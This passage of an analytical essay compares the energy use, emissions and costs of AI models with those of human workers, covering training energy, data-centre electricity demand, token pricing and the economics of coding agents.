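Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT emitted 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide per query, most of it a share of the emissions from training. For the human writer, they divided the average American's annual emissions, 15 tonnes, by the number of hours in a year. A 250-word page took 50 minutes at Mark Twain's pace, which came to about 1,400 grams for an American and 180 grams for a resident of India. Across two AI systems and the two countries, they reported that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per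 page. By the same method, they found that AI emitted 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration, which they assumed would take a professional 3.2 hours.

Critics objected most strongly to basing a page's footprint on everything the writer does in life. Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that nobody can take a person's total footprint and "attribute that to their profession". Stefan Pauliuk made a similar point in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. A yearly footprint includes holiday flights and home heating, which have nothing to do with writing. Pauliuk would instead count food and the office space a writer uses. He also doubted that one AI page replaces one human page, because people generate several versions and pick one. The writing rate for humans already includes their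 corrections.

These criticisms are sound, and they make the ratios of a thousand or more meaningless, but they don't reverse the result for a short draft. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that the writer's laptop alone emitted 27 grams while the writer worked on the page, 12 times as much as the ChatGPT query. The model also uses less energy. A 250-word page takes it about 0.2 Wh at 2 joules per token, while the brain of a writer working at Twain's pace uses 17 Wh. Someone would have to generate more than 80 versions before the model used as much as the brain. Pauliuk himself expected AI to do much better per unit of text, and said he objected to the quality of the science.

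Tomlinson and two of the original co-authors later worked with Shaolei Ren, a researcher on the environmental costs of computing, on a more cautious estimate. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren et al., 2024), they counted only the electricity that people use at home. An American used 0.85 kWh to write a 500-word page, and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, used 0.02 kWh, a ratio of 44. For a writer in India, the ratio was 3.4, because households there use less electricity.

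The estimate for Llama, about 105 joules per token, now looks high. It is 50 times the figure for a large model in a busy data centre today. Even by that estimate, the model used about 20 Wh, less than the 33 Wh the writer's brain would have used. Ren and colleagues warned that larger models might use more energy than people, especially people in India, but the measured energy for a page of plain text has fallen since then.

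They also defended the wide boundary, arguing that an employer rents part of a person's life and that wages pay for much more than the calories burned in typing, so environmental accounts should include the same things. That is a reasonable way to describe what human labour requires, but a poor way to predict what happens when a company starts using AI. A writer who loses an assignment to a chatbot still eats, heats a home and takes holidays, and the chatbot uses electricity in addition.

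Hunner (2026), a software developer, estimated that a day of using coding agents emitted about 715 grams of carbon dioxide, or 1.6% of an average American's daily footprint. *MADP* gives 3.5 kg for a day of office work, so the agents add about a fifth. If the programmer keeps the job, total emissions go up however efficient each token is, unless the agents let the company close some office space or the programmer skip the commute.

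### The efficiency of the brain

The brain draws far less power than AI hardware. It runs on 20 watts, while a single AI chip draws several hundred and a large data centre draws as much as a town. Many engineers conclude, contrary to Altman, that the brain is far more efficient, but efficiency also depends on how much each produces. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. At 2 joules per token, it can generate 50 million tokens a second, about three times as many as 5 million people all talking at 150 words a minute.

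One objection to this comparison is that speech is a small part of what the brain does. While someone talks, the brain also keeps the body alive and makes sense of what the person sees and hears. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this work belongs in the total because a brain can't switch it off. That is fair when the question is how much energy a person uses to produce a sentence. It doesn't show that the brain's machinery is less efficient, so Olin-Ammentorp also compared the basic operations.

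The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion *synapses*, the junctions where signals pass between cells. If each carries a signal 0.7 times a second on average, a 20-watt brain handles between 3.5 and 35 trillion signals a second for every watt. Olin-Ammentorp treats each signal as equal to one multiplication on a chip, while acknowledging that this is a drastic simplification. On this measure, most of the 170 AI chips in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fell below even the lower figure for the brain, though some that work with less precise numbers approached or passed it.

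The brain's lead over chips in memory is much larger. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, in the same place the brain computes. The largest chip in the survey held 0.288 terabytes. To make up for this, chips need to process requests in batches, whereas the brain reaches its efficiency while attending to a single conversation and responds immediately.

The comparison therefore depends on how many people share the machine. Luo and colleagues' server used about 30 joules per token when it worked on one problem at a time, as much as the whole body of someone talking, but less than 1 joule per token when busy. Altman sells a shared service, so the lower figure applies to his claim. A robot with its own onboard computer, shared with nobody else, would be much closer to the higher figure.

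## Should the energy of training a model and raising a person be counted?

Altman compares a finished model with a grown adult and leaves out the energy it took to produce either. He explained why in his Indian Express interview in New Delhi. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the interviewer, Anant Goenka, had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. A phone battery holds roughly 15 Wh, so the claimed figure is far too high for a chat answer.

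Outlook Business reported that Altman called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, and he made the same complaint to Forbes India. He said that training a person takes "20 years of life" and all the food eaten in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). Altman also counted human evolution, in which the 100 billion people who have ever lived learned to avoid predators and do science.

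Altman is right that comparisons are mismatched if they include the energy used to train a model but not the energy used to raise a person. Anyone who counts only the first should explain why. He would leave out both, but it is also possible to count both by spreading each over the work that follows it.

### Twenty years of food

At 100 watts, a human body uses about 17,500 kWh in its first 20 years. Forty years of work at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, so growing up adds 0.22 kWh to each working hour. The body uses another 0.1 kWh during that hour, which brings the total to 0.32 kWh, about three times the figure for work alone. The true total is a little lower, because a small child's body uses less than 100 watts.

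Counting only food leaves out much of the energy it takes to raise someone. Epoch AI puts total American energy use at 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year for 340 million people, or about 81,000 kWh each. Twenty years at that rate comes to 20 kWh for each hour the person later works, about 90 times the figure for food. But this method assigns a child a share of the energy used by every factory and lorry in the country. Critics found the same fault in the estimates of writers' carbon footprints.

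Stopping the count at age 20 is also hard to justify. If the energy used in childhood counts because nobody can work without growing up first, then the energy an adult uses on nights and weekends should count too. It adds about 0.34 kWh to each working hour, more than childhood does.

Including evolution makes the total much larger. If those 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average, their bodies used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kWh). Divided among the 8 billion people alive now, that is 330,000 kWh each, or 19 times the energy used in growing up.

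### What training adds to a prompt

If a model took 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to train and then answered 2.5 billion prompts a day for a year, it would answer about 912 billion prompts. Training would add about 0.05 Wh to each, which is small compared with Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for answering a prompt.

Recent models have taken much more energy to train. Epoch AI estimates that the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 GWh. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. It then multiplied by 2.03 for the other equipment in the servers and network, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips rarely run at full power. The number of chip-hours is the least certain input, since Epoch AI inferred it from vague public statements by xAI. Spread over the same 912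 billion prompts, 310 GWh adds 0.34 Wh to each, which equals Altman's figure for the answer. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so its training energy per prompt was higher.

Before the final run, a company pays for experiments, runs that fail and models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. At OpenAI's ratio, developing a model with a 310 GWh final run would take about 3,200 GWh in total. That is probably too high, because the ratio measures money rather than energy, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

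Estimates of training energy can be checked against OpenAI's total power use. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate and the chips ran at three quarters of full power, OpenAI used about 7,400 GWh in 2025. Epoch AI found that research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year, which would be about 3,700 GWh.

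| Energy counted | Total (GWh) | Added to each prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative training run | 50 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4's final run | 310 | 0.34 |
| The same run, with the model replaced after six months | 310 | 0.68 |
| Final run plus experiments, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio | 3,200 | 3.5 |
| Half of OpenAI's estimated electricity in 2025 | 3,700 | 4.1 |

The last two rows roughly agree, but both overstate the energy attributable to a chat prompt, because OpenAI's research also supports programming agents, video and the models it rents to other companies. Half of OpenAI's electricity went to inference. If chat had used all of that half, it would also come to 4.1 Wh per prompt, 12 times Altman's figure.

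It makes more sense to divide research energy among jobs in proportion to the inference energy each one uses. If research and inference use equal amounts, every job's energy doubles, so a 0.34 Wh answer becomes about 0.7 Wh and a 150 Wh agent task becomes 300 Wh. This method includes failed runs and frequent retraining, because it counts everything the company did in a year. The 0.7 Wh result is also close to Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a chatbot reply, which includes a share of development.

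Doubling could still be too high or too low. It may be too high because much of the research in 2025 went into models that people used in 2026, when its energy could be spread over more inference. It may be too low because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI found that the power needed for the largest runs has risen 2.2-fold a year, and expects a single run to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts in 2030. Three months at 4 gigawatts would use nearly 8,800 GWh, 28 times as much as training Grok 4. A leading model may also have a successor within months, which would leave far less time to use its training than a person's 40-year career.

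### Counting both

Zeinali and colleagues tested GLM 5.2 on 220 professional tasks. The model used 119 Wh per attempt and delivered work worth 1.85 hours of an expert's time.

| What is counted | Person (Wh) | Model (Wh) | Model's energy relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work alone, whole body | 185 | 119 | 64% |
| Work plus upbringing and development, whole body | 590 | 238 | 40% |
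| Work plus upbringing and development, brain only | 118 | 238 | 202% |
| Development for the model, no upbringing for the person | 185 | 238 | 129% |

Counting the energy of training the model and raising the person improves the comparison for the model, but only by a factor of 1.6, because the person's energy triples and the model's doubles. The model still uses less energy than the person's whole body and more than the brain alone. These figures use OpenAI's split between research and inference, which may make Z.ai's model look more efficient than it is, since a smaller company spreads the energy of development over fewer customers.

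So including Altman's "20 years" of raising a person supports his conclusion but makes little difference to it. The result could reverse if we count the energy of training the model but not of raising the person, as in the last row. There is a reasonable case for counting that way.

### Does handing work to a model save human energy?

People eat whether or not they do a particular task, so a writer who loses an assignment to a chatbot still eats. The brain also uses nearly the same power while daydreaming as while working on a hard problem. And no decision made today can change what a 40-year-old ate as a child.

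Training a model is also finished by the time anyone uses it, but companies pay to develop new models because they expect customers. Heavy use this year therefore leads to more training next year, while it doesn't lead people to have fewer children. An estimate of AI's effect on energy demand should therefore include the model's development but not the person's upbringing.

The best reply is that AI can be more efficient without reducing total energy use. An employee still eats when AI writes a report for them, but they can do something else with the time, so the same food supports more work. This is a fair defence of Altman's claim, which was about efficiency, but it gives no reason to expect lower energy use.

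Any energy saving has to come from equipment and buildings. A laptop uses at most 74 Wh over 1.85 hours, which is less than the model uses even without counting the energy used to develop the model. The worker's share of an office uses about 1.7 kWh in the same time, far more than the model, but an employer saves that energy only by giving up the space.

Another objection is that models learn from human writing. Ostrovsky notes that a modern model's training text is a significant share of everything on the internet. People who each took 20 years to grow up wrote nearly all of it, so the energy used to raise them should be counted for the model as well as for human workers.

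Altman could answer that training a model on writing doesn't use the writing up, and that people also learn from what others have written. Both points are true, and they remove evolution from the comparison. The model and the person both draw on what those 100 billion people worked out, so it makes no sense to count it for only one of them. That leaves the person's own 20 years and the model's own training to compare.

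Some critics rejected the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want technology equated with human beings and that it should "quietly recede into the background". A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) called Altman's worldview "distinctly anti-human" and linked it to transhumanism, a movement that the columnist says sees humans as already a kind of machine.

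In Altman's defence, he was answering a question about electricity, and measuring the energy behind a piece of work doesn't put a value on the worker. He brought up childhood to show that his critics' comparison was lopsided, then proposed one that leaves childhood out. But the critics are right that there is a problem with the arithmetic, because twenty years of food counts as training energy only if the purpose of those years was to produce a worker. Children also eat in order to live, and no formula can determine how much of their food to count towards work they do 30 years later.

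### The rebound effect

Even a model that beats a person on every measure could increase the world's energy use. The *rebound effect* is the rise in total use that can follow when each use becomes cheaper or more efficient. Suppose a company runs a million tasks at 10 Wh each, using 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in all, and new chips cut the energy per task to 1 Wh. With the same number of tasks, it would save 9 MWh. If lower prices lead it to run 4 million tasks, it uses 4 MWh and saves only 6 MWh, so the rebound cancels a third of the expected saving. If it runs 20 million tasks, it uses 20 MWh, twice the original amount. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

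AI looks like such a case. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet energy use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If the tenfold fall applied to all their work, those centres would have done about 15 times as much of it. The number of active users only tripled, so the work per user would have grown about fivefold.

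Heavier tasks, such as video, reasoning and agent work, account for much of that growth. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

Not all of this is rebound in the strict sense. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't do day-long jobs, so people wouldn't have given them such jobs even if electricity had been cheaper. Efficiency probably affects total consumption more through the supply of chips and power. The IEA describes shortages of memory chips, grid connections and gas turbines, which limit how fast companies can build. When customers want more computing than a company can supply, the company has a strong incentive to use the power saved by an efficient model to serve other customers. Total consumption then depends on how much capacity the company can build, and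 efficiency determines how much work it gets out of that capacity.

OpenAI's figure for energy per query is a poor guide to its total energy use. By the company's own numbers, 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.34 Wh each need an average of 35 megawatts, about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. Altman conceded in Delhi that concern about total energy use is fair.

Rebound can also occur across the whole economy. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. It also says AI could save the equivalent of 3% of the world's final energy consumption by then, for example by running factories and grids more efficiently, if companies overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills.

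### How much electricity data centres use

In April 2026 the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. It projected about 950 TWh for 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. Its 2025 forecast, *Energy demand from AI*, gave 945 TWh. The projection has barely changed because shortages of equipment have offset the boom in investment. The agency thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030 as those shortages ease.

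According to the IEA, data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use about 3% in 2030. Only part of that is for AI, since data centres also store files, stream films and process payments. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. A trade summary, Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA*, gives the 2030 figure as about 465 TWh, roughly half of all data-centre use. Dividing by three gives about 155 TWh for 2025, which is a third of data-centre use and around 0.5% of the world's electricity. The split is approximate, because ordinary data centres run some AI too.

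At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts. The world's data centres averaged about 55 gigawatts in 2025, or 7% of that.

Some forecasts are much higher. Gillin (2026) cites unnamed computer scientists who estimate that data centres could use up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2035 (*The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power*). The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*). A fifth of that is about 5,700 TWh, six times the IEA's projection for data centres in 2030. Reaching it by 2035 would take far faster growth than the IEA's central outlook projects.

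Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Gillin cites a projection that this will triple by 2028. Ostrovsky puts AI alone at a few percent in mid-2026, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%). But if recent growth continues, American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025.

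Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centre construction. Some analysts instead blame poor demand forecasts by the region's grid operator. Prices rose much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

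## What does it cost to have a model do a task?

Customers would barely notice if the electricity that runs AI doubled in price. At 2 joules per token, a large model uses 0.56 kWh to write a million tokens. That costs about 8 cents at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a company that buys power in bulk pays less. OpenAI charges $40 for a million tokens written by its leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is nearly 500 times the cost of the electricity.

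### Electricity's share of the price

An agent uses more energy for each token it writes, but the customer also pays for everything it reads. Providers charge the most for text the model writes (*output*), less for new text it reads (*input*), and much less still for text it re-reads from the cache (*cached input*). Hausfather's eight weeks with a coding agent used 3.2 billion tokens and about 170 kWh, or $25 of electricity. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, those tokens would cost about $2,700, nearly half of it for re-reading, and electricity would make up about 1% of the bill.

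The price also has to cover other expenses, and the chips alone cost far more than the power they draw. Suppose a provider rents an H100 chip, with its share of the server and the building, for $2 an hour. Epoch AI, in its estimate for GPT-4o, puts the chip's power draw in use at about 1,050 watts, so 16 cents of that rent pays for electricity. Most of the other $1.84 goes to the hardware, which its owner has to pay off within a few years, before newer chips make it uncompetitive. The chip could generate 1.8 million tokens in that hour, so the rent comes to $1.11 per million.

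### The cost of a finished task

A simple formula gives the cost of a successful outcome, the measure that OpenAI recommends to its customers:

cost per completed task = (model charge + checking hours × wage) ÷ success rate

Dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, a customer needs two on average and pays for the model and the checking each time. Checking hours should include the time someone spends writing the instructions.

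Suppose a task takes a person two hours. Each attempt by a model costs $4, the person spends half an hour checking the result, and half the attempts succeed. If the person earns $60 an hour, using the model costs on average ($4 + $30) ÷ 0.5, or $68, compared with $120 for doing the task by hand. At $8 an hour, using the model costs ($4 + $4) ÷ 0.5, or $16, the same as doing the task by hand.

Altman made his prediction in India, where many programmers earn far less than Americans do, and he didn't say whose wages he had in mind. At $8 an hour, a person's work costs $16,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. An employer in Delhi could therefore reach a different answer from one in San Francisco about whether a model costs less than a person for the same task.

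| Change to the example | Model route at $60 an hour | Model route at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 | $16 |
| Model charge falls from $4 to $0.40 | $61 | $9 |
| Checking takes 6 minutes | $20 | $10 |
| Success rate rises to 80% | $43 | $10 |
| Success rate falls to 25% | $136 | $32 |
| *Person does the whole task* | *$120* | *$16* |

Cheaper tokens matter most where wages are low. A tenfold price cut saves the low-wage employer 45% but the high-wage employer only about 11%, because checking makes up most of the high-wage employer's cost. Das reported that Altman told the Delhi roundtable OpenAI would "drive prices down more than anyone thinks is possible". Such a drop would save Indian employers a larger share of the cost of a task than it would save American employers.

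Rearranging the formula gives the point at which the model becomes the cheaper choice:

model charge < wage × (success rate × task hours − checking hours)

The part in brackets is the average human time each attempt saves. In the example it is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5, or half an hour, so a $4 charge pays off at any wage above $8 an hour. At a success rate of 25%, an attempt saves no time on average, so using the model wouldn't save money even if it were free.

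The formula assumes that a customer can keep trying until something works. Often a model that fails once will fail again in the same way, and a person has to take over. If the model tries once and a person does the task when it fails, the average cost is $94 at the higher wage, still less than $120, and $16 at the lower one. The break-even wage stays at $8. But both calculations assume that the checker catches every mistake, and a fault that reaches customers can cost far more than the task did.

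### How far prices have fallen

In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, quoted by Willison, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he said that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

List prices don't match that example. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $15 in May 2024, a fourfold drop. The smaller GPT-4o mini, released that July, cost $0.60, a hundredfold drop that is much closer to Altman's figure. It scored a few points below GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge and well above it on a test of programming. So Altman was roughly right about how far the price of GPT-4's abilities fell, but GPT-4o mini fits his claim better than GPT-4o does.

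Independent researchers have found yearly price falls both above and below tenfold. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching set scores on six benchmarks over three years. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The steepest drops came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a set of standard maths problems but only about 3-fold on the harder AIME contest. Tenfold a year is a fair round number, although it may be too optimistic for difficult work.

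The rule applies to a fixed level of ability, and many customers don't stay at one level. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) studied the prices of hundreds of models by market tier. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Prices of leading models showed no clear downward trend, largely because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as others on average. Even in the cheapest tier, prices fell more slowly than under Altman's rule, but a cheap model in 2026 can do much more than one in 2023.

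List prices in late 2026 follow the same pattern. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had each cut the price of their best model by 20%, to the same level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a lower price for cached text than OpenAI charges.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
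| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

*US dollars per million tokens*

A token from OpenAI's best model costs only a third less than a GPT-4 token did in 2023. People who always buy the best model have therefore gained mostly in ability, and the large savings have gone to those content with last year's ability. The average price companies pay has fallen faster than the top prices. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, showing a fourfold drop in a year. Some of that drop may come from agents, which re-read so much cached text that they pull down the average.

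### More tokens for each task

As tokens have become cheaper, customers have used far more of them. Altman said in June 2026 that OpenAI's heaviest user used about 100,000 tokens a month six years earlier, and that the figure had since grown a million-fold, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). He also said that cost was the second most common concern he heard from customers. Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow another 24-fold by 2030, mainly through companies' agents, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI拟大幅下调Token费用* (2026).

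Altman explained part of this growth in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October 2026 podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. According to Huxiu's Chinese account, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), he said that a few years ago it was hard to get much help by spending more than a dollar on computing for one problem. A customer can now set a team of agents on a task, or run 10,000 teams at once. OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Altman bet that within a year the company could repeat the proof for a hundredth of the cost.

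A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, but at the highest effort setting its pelican cost 89 cents, up from 63, so it must have used about 75% more tokens. At a lower setting, the cost fell from 18 cents to 12. The effort setting can affect cost more than the choice of model does. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $2.79 per task at its second-highest setting and $10.35 at its highest, although the price per token was the same.

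Token use can also fall enough to offset a higher price. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Willison quoted a coding test by the firm Artificial Analysis on which the two models cost about the same. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Prices fell by at most 60%, for cached text, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens.

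OpenAI's leaders therefore dislike charging by the token. "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense," its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026, according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs. Huxiu reports that OpenAI planned to charge for its next generation of models by the task, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if a model used unnecessary ones, because they wanted to see how the price was determined.

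If OpenAI charged a fixed price per task, it would take on the large risk of long or failed jobs, which customers bear now. In *FrontierPhysics*, GPT-6 Astra's median task cost $15.24 at the highest setting, but the mean was $26.91, and one task in twenty cost more than $90. To cover its costs, OpenAI would have to set the price near the mean, so customers would pay more than they do now on most tasks and much less on a few.

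### Do prices cover costs?

Employers benefit from a low price only while it lasts, and OpenAI spends far more than it earns. It had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026). In November, The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and $2.10 in the third, though the two losses may not include the same expenses.

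Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. It therefore spent $1.03 for each dollar of revenue. It had made an operating profit the quarter before.

Some observers conclude that investors are paying part of customers' bills and that prices will have to rise. Flat-rate subscriptions are their best evidence. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) reports that Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a plan that costs $100 a month. Twenty such days in a month would use about $2,200 worth of tokens at list prices, so Anthropic would lose money on that customer unless its costs were below 5% of the list price.

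The companies have begun to limit this kind of use. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's $200-a-month plan now provides half as much usage as before. Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, a popular agent program, on flat-rate plans and made them pay by use, according to Metacast's *The AI industry's existential race for profits*. Futurism reported that OpenAI and many of its competitors were debating whether to bill by the token instead of by the month.

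Others think that the companies make money on each token they sell but lose it on research. The earlier estimate that GPT-4o's chip time cost about $1 per million tokens supports this view, since OpenAI's list price of $15 would have left plenty of room for idle machines and the cost of reading prompts. CloudZero reports that OpenAI halves GPT-6 Astra's prices for customers who can wait for their answers, which it would be unlikely to do if the full price barely covered the cost of running the model.

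Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence because they cover the whole business. Anthropic develops leading models, so it surely spends more than $567 million a quarter on research. Without that spending it would have made an operating profit, so its customers as a group appear to pay more than it costs to serve them. OpenAI's accounts are harder to interpret because it serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, and Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of its computing in 2025.

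Providers probably make a profit on tokens sold at list price but sell tokens to their heaviest subscribers below cost. Research is also a recurring expense, and either customers or investors have to pay for it if customers want next year's best model.

Altman's complaint about token pricing concerns how OpenAI charges and doesn't show whether it charges enough to cover its costs. In June 2026 the company was considering large price cuts to win customers from Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Qianlong relayed. Competition may therefore keep prices down for some time, whatever OpenAI's costs are.

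If OpenAI did have to double its prices, the effect would again depend on wages. In the two-hour example, the charge per attempt would rise from $4 to $8. At a wage of $60 an hour, using the model would cost $76, still well below the $120 for a person working alone. At $8 an hour, it would cost $24, which is 50% more than the $16 for a person.

### People and models on the same problems

The largest savings so far come from hard problems with answers that are easy to check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists and estimated that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. For one problem, about a type of black hole, a physicist who had co-written the original paper took about a day to adapt the calculation. Other experts would have needed several days.

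Five agents tried every problem once, with access to the web and programming tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116.28.

| Model | Solved (of 50) | Total charge | Charge per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |
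| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $311.71 | $14.84 |

*The charge for GLM 5.3 is at list prices; the researchers used a cheaper flat-rate plan.*

An eight-hour day at $60 an hour costs $480, about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's charge per solved problem. But the table leaves out the cost of checking. Chandra and colleagues already had the answers, but a physicist with a new problem would have to check the model's work. If checking each answer took an hour at $60, a solved problem would cost $64 with GPT-6 Astra and $113 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek has the lowest charge, but it would cost more overall because its user would spend nearly half the checking time on wrong answers.

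With a success rate of 98%, the model is cheaper than the expert even where wages are low. If the expert earns $8 an hour, GPT-6 Astra's route would cost about $11, compared with $64 for the expert's day. People also make mistakes, and the comparison with an expert's wage doesn't account for them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and the model had been right.

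These problems suit a model unusually well because each has a definite answer and can be solved with known techniques, and a physicist had already chosen the question. *FrontierPhysics* uses longer research tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's average charge for those was more than ten times as high.

Models fail much more often at ordinary freelance work. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for the model before it. If that score is the chance of an acceptable result, the break-even formula implies that even if the older model were free, a client would save money only if checking its work took less than 18% of the time needed to do the project by hand. For the newer model, the limit is 41%.

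In frontier mathematics, almost all of the cost comes from failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures, with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. If each of its 66 failures used the full $300, they cost $19,800 in total. That puts the cost of each success at roughly $10,000, about what a mathematician on $60 an hour would earn in a month. A mathematician could easily spend more than a month on one of these conjectures without resolving it.

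## Have companies saved money by using AI in place of staff?

Some companies have finished particular projects for much less than staff alone would have cost. Few can show a saving across the whole business, and some have spent far more on AI than they planned. Most of the evidence is about programming, which Forbes India had also asked Altman about.

### Bills for coding agents

In July 2026 Hindu BusinessLine reported that AI coding costs nearly three times as much per year as the average Indian software developer earns. The surviving extract, in Instahyre's *India Inc. in flux* (2026), contains no salary figure, survey or calculation. The extract's subheading matches, word for word, a sentence in IANS's *AI coding costs likely to exceed average developer salaries by 2028* (2026), a news agency story from three weeks earlier about a forecast by the research firm Gartner. Gartner is therefore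 probably one of the newspaper's sources. But Gartner (2026) predicted only that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. Both claims can be true only if Indian salaries are far below the average Gartner meant.

The newspaper's figure of "nearly triple" looks high compared with measured spending. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that put no limit on its developers' tokens. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $10,300 a year, which is triple a salary of $3,400. Hausfather's heavier use would cost about $17,500 a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, which is triple a salary of $5,800. The newspaper's claim could be true of low-paid programmers who use agents heavily, but it probably doesn't describe the average Indian company.

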